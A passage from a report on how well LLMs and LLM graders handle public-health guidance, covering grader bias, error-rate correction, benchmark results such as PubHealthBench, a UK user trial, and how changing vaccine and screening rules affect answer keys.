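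Ghafouri did not test dates or durations, and the evidence on them is thinner. In the closest results, GPT-4o-mini had trouble with dates in Laufer and colleagues' clinical notes, and the grader in *CliniCIRCA* missed timing errors. Neither result concerns public-health guidance.

Graders have particular difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight grader designs on notes that AI systems had written from medical consultations. Each grader scored flawed notes and correct versions of the same notes. The graders gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% when it left something out. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-OSS-120B's better results on completeness may be due to the reference answer, which shows what a response should include. The reference answer would help less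 if it lacked the same detail as the response.

The graders at UKHSA were not independent of the models they tested, either. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions and reference answers, sorted the errors by type, and was both one of the four graders and one of the models tested. If it misread a passage when writing a question, it could repeat the misreading when it labelled an answer as a contradiction. The experts' review of 800 questions limits this risk for the questions and reference answers, but the error labels had no similar review.

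GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-14B also graded a test they had taken. Earlier research has found that graders can favour their own answers and those of closely related models. The five highest scorers on the free-text questions were all from OpenAI, as is GPT-4o-mini. Any favouritism may well have had little effect on the scores, since three of the five also led the multiple-choice test, which needs no grader, and GPT-4o-mini ranked only twelfth of 24 under its own grading.

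Favouritism is also easy to misdiagnose. Ghafouri's graders seemed to catch fewer errors in the work of agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for error type. A fair test would therefore check whether a grader catches the same mistakes in answers from related and unrelated models.

### When the grader knows a different rule

A grader may also have learned a public-health rule in training that differs from the one in the passage. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. They told 13 graders to judge each answer against the reference supplied, then checked whether the graders did.

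The results below are for science questions where the false reference was plausible, as a wrong waiting period usually is.

| Grader | Reference supplied | Failed answers that matched it | Passed answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | True | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | False | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | True | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | False | 5.9% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | True | 0.1% | 1.1% |
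| GPT-5 | False | 0.2% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B made opposite errors. Suppose each model would itself answer that children may return to school after 24 hours, while the passage gives 48. If both graded as they did in this experiment, GPT-4o's errors would mostly be marking the correct answer, "48 hours", wrong. Llama-3.3-70B would mostly err by marking "24 hours" correct, so advice that is too early would go unrecorded.

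Better instructions helped only a little. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its loss of accuracy on these questions fell from 22 points to 20. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict, as PubHealthBench's prompt does, reduced the loss to 18 points. But when the false references were random rather than plausible, reasoning first increased the loss from 49 points to 66.

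The problem may be smaller in public health for two reasons. First, the graders followed the reference more closely on facts that change quickly, perhaps because their confidence in those facts was lower, and official periods do change. Second, newer models may be better at following the reference, since GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than three points on any question set. The study did not include GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, so their behaviour is unknown.

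A grader that accepts what it receives as true has the opposite weakness. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four recent models as graders of answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The grader received the titles, dates and summaries of both the cited standard and its replacement, and in some tests also a line from a record of replacements.

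For 24 outdated citations, the team removed the replacement standard from the record, so the record wrongly showed the old one as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 from the documents alone but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. When the team warned the graders that the record was incomplete, the first three models caught most of the citations the faulty record had made them miss, but false alarms also returned.

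A reference answer in a guidance test could have the same effect as that record. If it omits a condition from the passage, a compliant grader may well pass an answer that omits the condition too. This is another reason for experts to check the fields for each question before grading starts.

### Correcting a measured error rate

If a grader flags 8% of a model's answers for timing errors, the true error rate may be higher or lower, because some flags will be wrong and the grader will have missed some errors. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They can correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

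The formula uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of true errors it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound answers it clears. Researchers can estimate both from answers that people have also marked. Suppose sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 95%.

If π is the true error rate, the flags consist of 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the sound ones:

$$0.08 = 0.70\,\pi + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)$$

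Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 0.046$$

The true rate is therefore about 4.6%, a little over half of what the grader reported. For 1,000 answers, the numbers are roughly these:

| | Timing error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
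| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 906 | 920 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 80 flags, or 40%, are right. The grader wrongly flags just 5% of sound answers, but sound answers are so much more common than wrong ones that these false alarms outnumber the real errors it finds. Someone therefore has to read each flagged answer before counting it as a timing error. The share of correct flags falls as errors become rarer. Ghafouri calculated that 63% of the best grader's warnings would be right if 5% of runs contained an error, but only 25% if 1% did.

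The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the grader passed 93% of sound answers instead of 95%, the same 8% flag rate would imply a true rate of 1.6%, and at 97% it would imply 7.5%. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 95%, any sensitivity from 60% to 80% gives a true rate between 4.0% and 5.5%.

Researchers therefore need a fairly large set of answers marked by people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flagged share and the grader's two rates. In the example, with 760 graded answers and each rate measured on 100 answers, the interval runs from zero to about 11%. If people instead marked 500 sound answers and 50 wrong ones, it would run from about 0.5% to 9%. When errors are rare, the extra effort should go mainly into marking sound answers.

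The correction is unreliable when the grader barely separates wrong answers from sound ones. In the invented kappa table, the grader caught two of ten errors and cleared 82 of 90 sound answers, so its sensitivity was 20% and its specificity 91%. The correction's denominator is then only 0.11, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the flagged share by nine. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. If a grader flags nothing, its result sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some answers, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.

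The formula also assumes that the grader's two rates are the same across all the answers it marks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measured GPT-5.4's rates on 164 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, then used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption of constant rates among its limitations.

Applying the same correction to every chatbot's score assumes that the grader misses the same share of each one's errors, which is doubtful when a benchmark compares many chatbots. A wrong date is easier to find in a single plain sentence than in four paragraphs of otherwise sensible advice. The grader would miss more errors from a chatbot that writes long answers, and the shared correction would make that chatbot look safer than it is. Ideally, people would mark a sample of answers from each chatbot, or at least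 from each broad style of answer.

### Pairs of answers that differ only in the time

A random sample of answers is a poor way to measure how well a grader catches timing errors. If 5% of answers contain one, a sample of 100 will include about five, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Researchers could instead take real answers that experts have accepted and change only the timing of the advice, so that they know what is wrong with each altered copy.

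The school rule could produce a set like this:

| Version of the answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| "Keep your child at home until 48 hours after the last episode." | Sound |
| "Keep your child at home until two days after the last episode." | Sound |
| "Keep your child at home until 24 hours after the last episode." | Too early |
| "Keep your child at home until 48 hours after the first episode." | Too early |
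| "Your child must stay at home until 72 hours after the last episode." | Too late |

The second version is a control, because a grader that fails it is reacting to a change of wording rather than advice. Ghafouri used 60 harmless edits as controls, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal. The fourth version keeps the number but changes the event the time is counted from, which would expose a grader that only looks for "48 hours".

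The grader should mark each version separately, with the same question and guidance passage, and without knowing that the answer belongs to a set. Ghafouri's score for such pairs subtracts the share in which the grader flagged only the sound version from the share in which it flagged only the wrong one. Suppose there are 200 pairs with these results:

| Grader's verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags only the wrong version | 130 |
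| Flags only the sound version | 6 |
| Flags both | 14 |
| Flags neither | 50 |

The score is (130 − 6) / 200, or 0.62. Sensitivity is higher, at 72%, because it also counts the 14 pairs in which the grader flagged both versions and so showed no sign of having noticed the time. The difference between sensitivity and the score can be much larger. When Ghafouri's graders saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. They caught more than half of the errors, but their score on pairs was close to zero.

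A flag should count only if the grader gives the right reason. Shah and colleagues applied this rule, so a grader that flagged an outdated citation as a content error, for example, got no credit. In a timing test, the grader would have to say whether the period was too short or too long. The test should also report results for early and late advice separately, because a grader with mostly cautious rules to draw on might accept any delay.

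Shah and colleagues also kept some answers the same and changed the date in the question. For example, a parent might ask whether a child can go back to school on Thursday morning. "Yes, Thursday is fine" is correct if the last episode was on Monday evening and too early if it was on Wednesday evening. The answer is worded the same way in both cases, so the grader has to compare the dates.

A further variation would test whether the grader relies on the passage or on its training. The researchers would change the period from 48 hours to 72 in both the reference answer and the passage, then rerun the grader on the same answers. A grader that follows the passage should now pass "72 hours" and fail "48 hours". If its verdicts stay the same, it was relying on its training, and its good results on the English rule would not carry over to a country with a different rule.

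Nobody appears to have published a check of this kind for public-health guidance. It would take little expert time, because a program can produce most of the altered answers and experts need only confirm that each change has the intended effect. However, each edited answer contains one clear error, whereas o1's answer about scabies combined a wrong period with a wrong starting event. If real errors are harder to spot than edited ones, the check will overestimate the grader's sensitivity, and a Rogan–Gladen correction based on it will underestimate the true error rate.

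## How often do models depart from the guidance?

In the 2025 PubHealthBench results, the best model failed about a quarter of the free-text questions, and some small models failed four fifths. Harris and colleagues tested models available in spring 2025, so these figures do not describe the chatbots people use now. Models did far better when they could choose from a list of options or read the guidance first. In a separate trial, people who used a chatbot did much worse than the same chatbot working alone.

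### The 2025 baseline

The table compares the two versions of the test for ten of the 24 models, using the same 760 questions.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.8% | 74% (71.0 to 77.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 71% (67.2 to 73.7) |
| o3-Mini | 88.3% | 70% (66.9 to 73.4) |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 61% (57.4 to 64.3) |
| GPT-4.5 | 92.9% | 59% (55.7 to 62.6) |
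| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87.8% | 59% (55.1 to 62.1) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.3% | 52% (48.8 to 55.9) |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.8% | 39% (36.1 to 43.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 19% (16.2 to 21.7) |
| Phi-4-4B | 81.7% | 19% (15.9 to 21.5) |

Three models scored above 90% on multiple choice, compared with 88% for people using a search engine. Every model scored lower in free text, with the smallest drop for o1, at just under 18 points, and drops of more than 60 points for both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-4B. The intervals for GPT-4.1 and o3-Mini overlap with o1's, so o1's lead may be partly due to chance.

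Models' multiple-choice scores poorly predicted their free-text scores. GPT-4.5 ranked first on multiple choice but fifth on free text. Phi-4-14B scored six points higher than Gemma-3-12B on multiple choice but 13 points lower on free text.

GPT-4o's fall of about 20 points looks modest partly because its multiple-choice score was already low. It refused roughly one in eight multiple-choice questions, and Harris and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. On the questions it answered, it scored 91.8%, the same as o1.

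Models did best on guidance written for the public. o1 passed on 86% of those questions, compared with 71% for clinical guidance and 70% for professional guidance. The interval for public guidance (76.5% to 91.9%) is wide enough to imply only about 80 questions, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for professional guidance (64.9% to 74.4%). The weaker models showed the same pattern. Phi-4-4B, for example, scored 29% on public guidance and 17% on professional guidance.

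Harris and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because the public are probably the users most at risk from a wrong answer. That seems fair, although o1 still failed about one in seven questions on public guidance, and the smaller models failed far more.

### Why scores fall without options

Lucky guesses explain very little of the drop. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among the seven options for the rest:

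$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{7}$$

GPT-4.5's score of 92.9% gives a *k* of nearly 92%, so guessing accounts for about one of the 34 points it lost. For Phi-4-4B, guessing accounts for about three of the 63 points lost.

Recognition and elimination probably matter much more. A model that can rule out five of the six wrong options will be right half the time without recalling the rule. A model with only partial recall of the school rule on diarrhoea may pick "48 hours" from a list but write "24 hours" when it has to produce the number itself.

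*Medmarks*, the suite of medical tests published in May 2026, also provides evidence that the options affect the result. Its team ran most of the multiple-choice tests three times, shuffling the options in two of the runs. On one test of 100 unusual medical questions, Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored 11 points higher in its best run than in its worst. When the order stayed the same, the gap was two points.

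The free-text test is also stricter, because the grader fails answers that omit a key detail or add something the grader's passages don't support. Part of the drop therefore comes from models adding unsupported details to correct answers.

Extra recommendations probably account for the smaller part of the errors. Harris and colleagues report that some answers failed because of them, but that the main problems were omissions and contradictions. The split is approximate because a model sorted the errors and no human check of its sorting was published.

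o1 failed about 200 of the 760 questions. Because the manual review of its errors gave no rate, nobody can tell how many of those failures involved advice that was too early or too late.

### What changes when the model can read the guidance

Feldman and colleagues tested 11 openly downloadable models with retrieval, in which a search program selects passages of guidance to give the model along with each question. The table shows how accuracy changed on the 7,929 multiple-choice questions, using each model's best result with retrieval.

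| Model | Without guidance | With retrieved guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.7% | 98.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.1% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Phi-4-4B | 81.8% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.6% | 66.4% |

With retrieval, all of the 11 models except the smallest, Gemma-3-1B, beat the 92.5% that GPT-4.5 had scored on the same questions without it. Most models did best with three to five passages, because further passages brought in more irrelevant text. A small model that a health agency can run on its own computers may therefore outperform a much larger one without retrieval, and the agency can update the passages without retraining the model.

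The best scores are higher than the estimated ceiling of 97%, which allowed for guesses on faulty questions with two equally good options. A model given the passage can choose the option worded most like it, which is probably how the scores exceeded 97%. Accuracy of 99% therefore shows that models can match an option to a text, but it is weaker evidence that they would state the rule correctly in their own words.

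Feldman and colleagues also tested free-text answers, using the 760 reviewed questions and up to 15 passages for each question. Medium and large models typically gave complete answers 88 to 97% of the time. But the best model passed on faithfulness only 64% of the time, and most of the larger models passed between half and two thirds of the time.

Many of those failures may be harmless, because this grader is given only one passage and fails correct advice that a model has copied from another passage.

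Extra guidance can mislead even when it is official. For example, if a model answered the scabies question correctly but added that an outbreak is over for reporting purposes once treatment is complete, a care home might stop checking residents weeks too soon. Feldman and colleagues similarly argue that additional recommendations make an answer less precise and give readers more to misunderstand.

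Better searching reduces departures from the guidance. When the right passage was further down the search results, faithfulness fell sharply but completeness fell only slightly. Models seem to have drawn on the passages listed first and also included the right rule.

These results can't be compared directly with o1's 74%, because the models, grader and criteria differed. The choice of criteria alone makes a large difference. If a model passed 95% of the time on completeness and 64% on faithfulness, between 59% and 64% of its answers would pass on both. A report could therefore describe the same answers as "95% complete" or "about 60% correct". Feldman and colleagues report no free-text results without retrieval, so their study doesn't show how much retrieval improved the answers.

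It doesn't show whether retrieval prevents timing errors in free text either, because the grader was unreliable on factual consistency, the criterion that would cover them. The search was also easier than the one a public chatbot faces, because it covered only British guidance. A search of the whole web could return the Australian rule for the child with diarrhoea.

### Newer models

*Medmarks* tested 61 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its PubHealthBench results cover only multiple-choice questions. The average score was 83.1%, the highest for any test in the suite that a program can score.

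That average is lower than GPT-4.5's 92.5%, but it isn't evidence that models have got worse, because *Medmarks* included many small models that pull the average down. Some have only 3 or 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The result mainly shows that the multiple-choice version is now so easy that it can't separate the best models, since GPT-4.5 was already within five points of the estimated ceiling in 2025.

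Neither *Medmarks* nor the two UKHSA papers report a free-text PubHealthBench score for these newer models or for any leading model released since. Newer models may well score higher than o1 did, but their multiple-choice results are not enough to show it.

Other results in *Medmarks* are a reason for caution. The suite ranks models by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others on the same test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the automatically scored tests, most of which are multiple choice, but eighth of the 12 models that took the open-ended tests. The two groups of tests had different questions, but GPT-4.5 had a similar fall on PubHealthBench.

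The closest evidence on free-text advice from newer models is the American study of preventive care, in which Claude Opus 4.8 matched 88% of official recommendations in 2026. The study used another country's guidance and a more lenient standard, so its result can't replace the missing British one.

### How bad is a bad answer?

Another British benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, scores each answer between 0 and 1. These scores can show how widely quality varies, whereas a pass rate doesn't show how wrong the failed answers were. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* how they built it from 2,781 pages of gov.uk.

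A language model read each page and wrote nine questions with expected answers. It wrote the questions as if imaginary people of different ages, incomes, levels of education and parts of the UK were asking them, because the right answer on gov.uk often depends on who is asking. The team based the style of the questions on posts from online forums such as Reddit to make them sound natural. The topics include benefits, tax and childcare, and there is no separate score for health in the results.

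Scoring takes three steps:

1. A small model checks whether the chatbot has declined to answer. If so, the answer gets no score.
2. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, splits the chatbot's answer into single claims. It has already split the expected answer into single facts.
3. Llama-3.1-8B then decides which of the claims the expected answer supports.

Precision (*P*) is the share of the chatbot's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (*R*) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

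$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the expected answer on the school rule has four facts: keep the child at home, for 48 hours, counted from the last episode, with no need for a doctor's letter. A chatbot that says 24 hours but gets the other three facts right has a precision and recall of 0.75, so it scores 0.75. A chatbot that gives all four facts and six other claims has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.57. The first answer scores higher, even though following it would send the child back too early. A mean of 0.8 therefore doesn't imply that 80% of answers are safe to follow.

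The benchmark is more informative about how much the scores vary. These are the results for four of the 11 models when the prompt included no example answers.

| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

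Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, but its mean was only 0.81, so a minority of very poor answers must have pulled the mean down. For example, if one answer in six scored 0 and the others scored 0.96, the mean would be about 0.80 and the standard deviation about 0.36, which is close to the reported result. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median but fewer very bad answers. Someone asking a single question might reasonably prefer it, because they see one answer and not the average.

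In research led by the Open Data Institute, models very rarely declined to answer, so users got little warning when an answer was poor. Llama-3.1-8B stated that a court order was essential to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, when it wasn't. This is the same kind of error as requiring a stool test before a child returns to school. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't.

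The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained, on average, nearly 17 more claims than the expected answers. Under the formula, a mean of 0.87 is possible only if Llama-3.1-8B accepted at least 77% of those claims. The expected answers are only about 500 characters long, so Llama must often have accepted several claims based on one fact. Majithia and colleagues checked samples of 100 outputs by hand and report close agreement with human judgment, but they give no kappa for this step.

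When the prompt included three example answers, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, but five of those six also scored lower. The decreases were small, from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, but they suggest that chatbots don't reliably keep the official facts and leave out the rest when they write less.

### When a person asks the questions

All these tests give the model a complete question and grade its answer. In real use, a person has to decide what to tell the chatbot and what to take from its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this in a 2024 trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

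Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five choices ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

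| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

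Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, each model named a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of its conversations, well below its rate when given the full scenario. One reason was that users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added to it. Second, even when the model had named a relevant condition, many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

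The models were also inconsistent. When two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a chatbot gave a UK participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Scores on ordinary test questions did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues selected medical exam benchmark questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests in which a language model played the patient weren't much better at predicting the problems. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were at best weakly related to real people's.

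A free-text score on a benchmark like PubHealthBench therefore applies only when the question already contains the relevant facts. A parent who leaves out the child's age or infection may get the wrong rule, as in the STEC case. The parent might also read "48 hours after the last episode", remember only "48 hours", and count from the first episode, so the child would go back too early even though the answer would pass.

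The trial doesn't show how often this happens with public-health guidance. Working out what is wrong with a patient is harder than looking up a rule, and a question such as "How long should my child stay off school?" already contains most of what the chatbot needs. The gap was also much smaller for choosing a course of action, which is closer to what guidance covers, than for naming a condition. It would therefore be wrong to cut o1's 74% by the same proportion as scores fell in the trial. The trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for real users, and they recommend testing with people before any chatbot gives health advice to the public.

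## Which guidance counts when it changes or when official bodies disagree?

Whether advice is "too early" or "too late" depends on the country and the date. In the UK, the age for a toddler's second measles vaccine changed on 1 January 2026. A 40-year-old woman is due a mammogram in the United States but not in England. PubHealthBench measures agreement with UKHSA guidance as of 8 January 2025, so by December 2026 its answer key was almost two years old.

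Harris and colleagues based 31% of their questions on documents revised during 2024, which gives a rough idea of how fast an answer key becomes outdated. If even one in ten of those questions got a new answer, about 3% of the key would go out of date each year.

Answers about vaccines probably go out of date faster. Since the team collected the guidance, the UK has changed its childhood vaccine schedule twice, in July 2025 and January 2026. Judging by the width of the published confidence intervals, nearly a quarter of the questions concern immunisation and the diseases that vaccines prevent.

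### A vaccine dose that moved by 22 months

In January 2025, UK children were due the MMR vaccine at one year and again at three years and four months. A year later, the NHS replaced MMR in the routine programme with MMRV, which also protects against chickenpox (varicella), and moved the second dose to 18 months. *Vaccine update* (2025), a government newsletter for vaccination staff, sets out which children follow which schedule.

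| Date of birth | At 12 months | At 18 months | At 3 years 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 or later | MMRV | MMRV | No measles vaccine |
| 1 July to 31 December 2024 | MMR | MMRV | MMRV |
| 1 September 2022 to 30 June 2024 | MMR | No measles vaccine | MMRV |
| 1 January 2020 to 31 August 2022 | MMR | No measles vaccine | MMR, with a possible catch-up dose of MMRV later |
| Before 2020 | MMR | No measles vaccine | MMR |

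These birth dates all follow from the day the programme began, 1 January 2026. On that day, children born on 1 January 2025 turned one, those born on 1 July 2024 turned 18 months, and those born on 1 September 2022 reached three years and four months.

Suppose parents ask when their child should have their second dose of measles vaccine. The table below grades two possible answers against the old key and against the current rule for two children.

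| Answer | Key from January 2025 | Current rule, born 1 March 2025 | Current rule, born 1 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At 3 years 4 months" | Correct | Start too late, by 22 months | Correct |
| "At 18 months" | Start too early, by 22 months | Correct | Start too early, by 22 months |

The younger child was due the dose on 1 September 2026, but a parent who followed the old answer would wait until 1 July 2028. The old answer is still right for the older child.

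If a model applied only the new rule in December 2026, its answer to the older child's parents might be that the dose was overdue and they should book it now. The child would then get the dose about seven months early. *The UK immunisation schedule* (2026), a chapter of the Green Book, advises against vaccinating before the scheduled age without a clear clinical reason. The dose would still count towards the two that children need by school entry, because the child is over 18 months old.

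The Green Book chapter lists the ages of 12 and 18 months and refers readers elsewhere for older children. UKHSA's *What is the MMRV vaccine and is my child eligible* (2025) gives the same two ages, but only for children born on or after 1 January 2025. A question therefore has to include the child's date of birth, which someone writing it from a single passage may not think to add.

The name of the vaccine matters too. A child born in October 2024 has the second dose against measles at 18 months but the second dose of MMRV at three years and four months, as *A guide to vaccinations for children aged 18 months* explains to parents. A grader that treated "second dose against measles" and "second dose of MMRV" as equivalent would mark a correct answer wrong.

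*Vaccine update* came out on 24 December 2025, eight days before the new schedule took effect. A parent who asked on 28 December about a child turning 18 months on 5 January needed the new rule, although the old one was still in force when they asked. A grader should therefore use the rule that will apply when the person acts on the advice, even if a different rule applies when they ask.

### How an old key fails a correct model

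PubHealthBench's free-text prompt doesn't specify a date for the UKHSA guidance, so it is reasonable for a model to give the current rule. If the stored answer is "3 years 4 months" and the model answers "18 months", the grader will mark it wrong. The multiple-choice prompt is fairer because it gives the date, but answering correctly still requires knowledge of both rules and when each applied.

A few outdated answers can change which model ranks first. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key have changed. Model A has learned the current guidance and answers 80% of questions correctly under it. Model B, trained in 2024, answers 78% correctly under the old guidance. If each model does equally well on changed and unchanged questions, and no new answer matches an old one, they score as follows:

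| | Old key | Current key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, up to date | 76% | 80% |
| Model B, out of date | 78% | 74% |

If the answer key is out of date, a model that gives outdated advice can rank first. Retrieval can make this worse, because a model that looks up current guidance will give more answers that the old key marks wrong.

### Breast screening at 40 or 50

The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended in 2024 that women at average risk of breast cancer have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. In England, the NHS invites women every three years between 50 and 71, and a woman's first invitation may not come until shortly before she turns 53.

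Suppose a woman who has just turned 40 asks when to start routine screening.

| Answer | Under the US recommendation | Under the English programme |
|---|---|---|
| "Now, then every two years" | Correct | Added |
| "Between 50 and 53, then every three years" | Start too late, by at least 10 years | Correct |
| "At 50, then every two years" | Start too late, by 10 years | Second test too early, by a year |

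The third answer was the Task Force's recommendation until 2024. Between 2016 and 2024, it recommended screening every two years from age 50 and left women in their forties to decide individually whether to be screened. A model that gives this answer to an American may just be out of date. If it gives the same answer to a woman in England, it may be applying American guidance to the wrong country, repeating an old American rule, or both.

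Naming the country doesn't always identify a single rule either. The American Cancer Society's 2015 guideline recommends yearly mammograms from age 45, with the option to start at 40. A question about "US guidance" therefore has to name the organisation as well.

### The American childhood schedule in 2026

A question about American childhood vaccines could have a disputed answer even if it named the country, the organisation and the date. In January 2026, CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American children's doctors, and others had sued over the new schedule and over changes to ACIP, the panel that advises CDC on vaccines. In March, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in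 their favour.

Techdirt, an openly critical blog, says the January schedule was modelled on Denmark's and that there was no sign ACIP had asked for it. According to the blog, the court found that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had not followed administrative procedure law when he changed the schedule or when he formed the new panel. Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal* also reports that the court's order halted the modified schedule.

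The government appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that ACIP could not meet because the court might also block any new members Kennedy appointed (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The order may be overturned on appeal. One of the appeal judges could not tell what legal authority the block on appointments was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

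At the time of that hearing, the January schedule was on hold and the earlier one should have applied. Anyone writing an answer key for December 2026 would have to check whether the appeals court had ruled since then.

Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes an executive order from President Trump that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and calls on parents and doctors to space out vaccinations. The order is an official document, but it comes from the president, not a health agency. Anyone building a benchmark that accepts "official US guidance" has to decide whether to include the order.

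The AAP publishes its own vaccine schedule, which has differed from CDC's since 2025. For example, the AAP recommends a yearly flu vaccine for children from six months of age, as CDC did before January 2026. CDC's January schedule left the decision for healthy children to parents and doctors.

Suppose a model says that a healthy three-year-old should have the flu vaccine this winter. By CDC's schedule, that answer was correct in December 2025, too strong in January, and presumably correct again in March, although the medical evidence had hardly changed. It was correct throughout by the AAP's schedule.

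### A chatbot that uses only official sources

The White House launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising answers only from official government sources. The next day, CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Gounder, the network's medical correspondent and a specialist in infectious diseases, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other topics, and reported that it got some things right and others wrong.

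The chatbot's health answers cite CDC and other agencies that Kennedy runs. If it repeats their pages accurately, it will pass any test that uses those pages as the answer key, even where the pages are wrong. A chatbot that draws only on these agencies can't give a second opinion on their advice, although Kennedy said on the day of the launch that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor.

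A set of 37 questions can reveal particular errors, but it is too small to measure how common they are. Even if a chatbot answered all 37 correctly, it might still be wrong on about 8% of similar questions.

The chatbot also changed soon after its launch. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported on 1 October that the chatbot had stopped answering some political questions, including ones about the 2020 election, on which it had at first contradicted the president. The report was not about health, but the change shows why a test should record the date each answer was collected as well as the date of the guidance.

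### Should the grader follow the agency or the evidence?

Grading against the national agency's guidance is clear and easy to check because anyone can compare a grade with the official text. The benchmark's developers also do not have to settle medical disputes. The agency's rules determine what people can get, so a woman of 40 in England who follows the American advice will not receive an NHS invitation. Some measures, such as keeping children with diarrhoea out of school, also work better if everyone follows the same rule.

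However, this method rewards a model for repeating an agency's mistakes. Training a model to score well could make it less safe. If CDC adopted the president's advice to space out vaccines, a model that passed this on to parents would get full marks in an American test. A British grader would call the same advice too late, because the Green Book chapter warns that delaying a baby's first vaccines beyond eight weeks leaves them unprotected against infections that can be very severe at that age, such as whooping cough.

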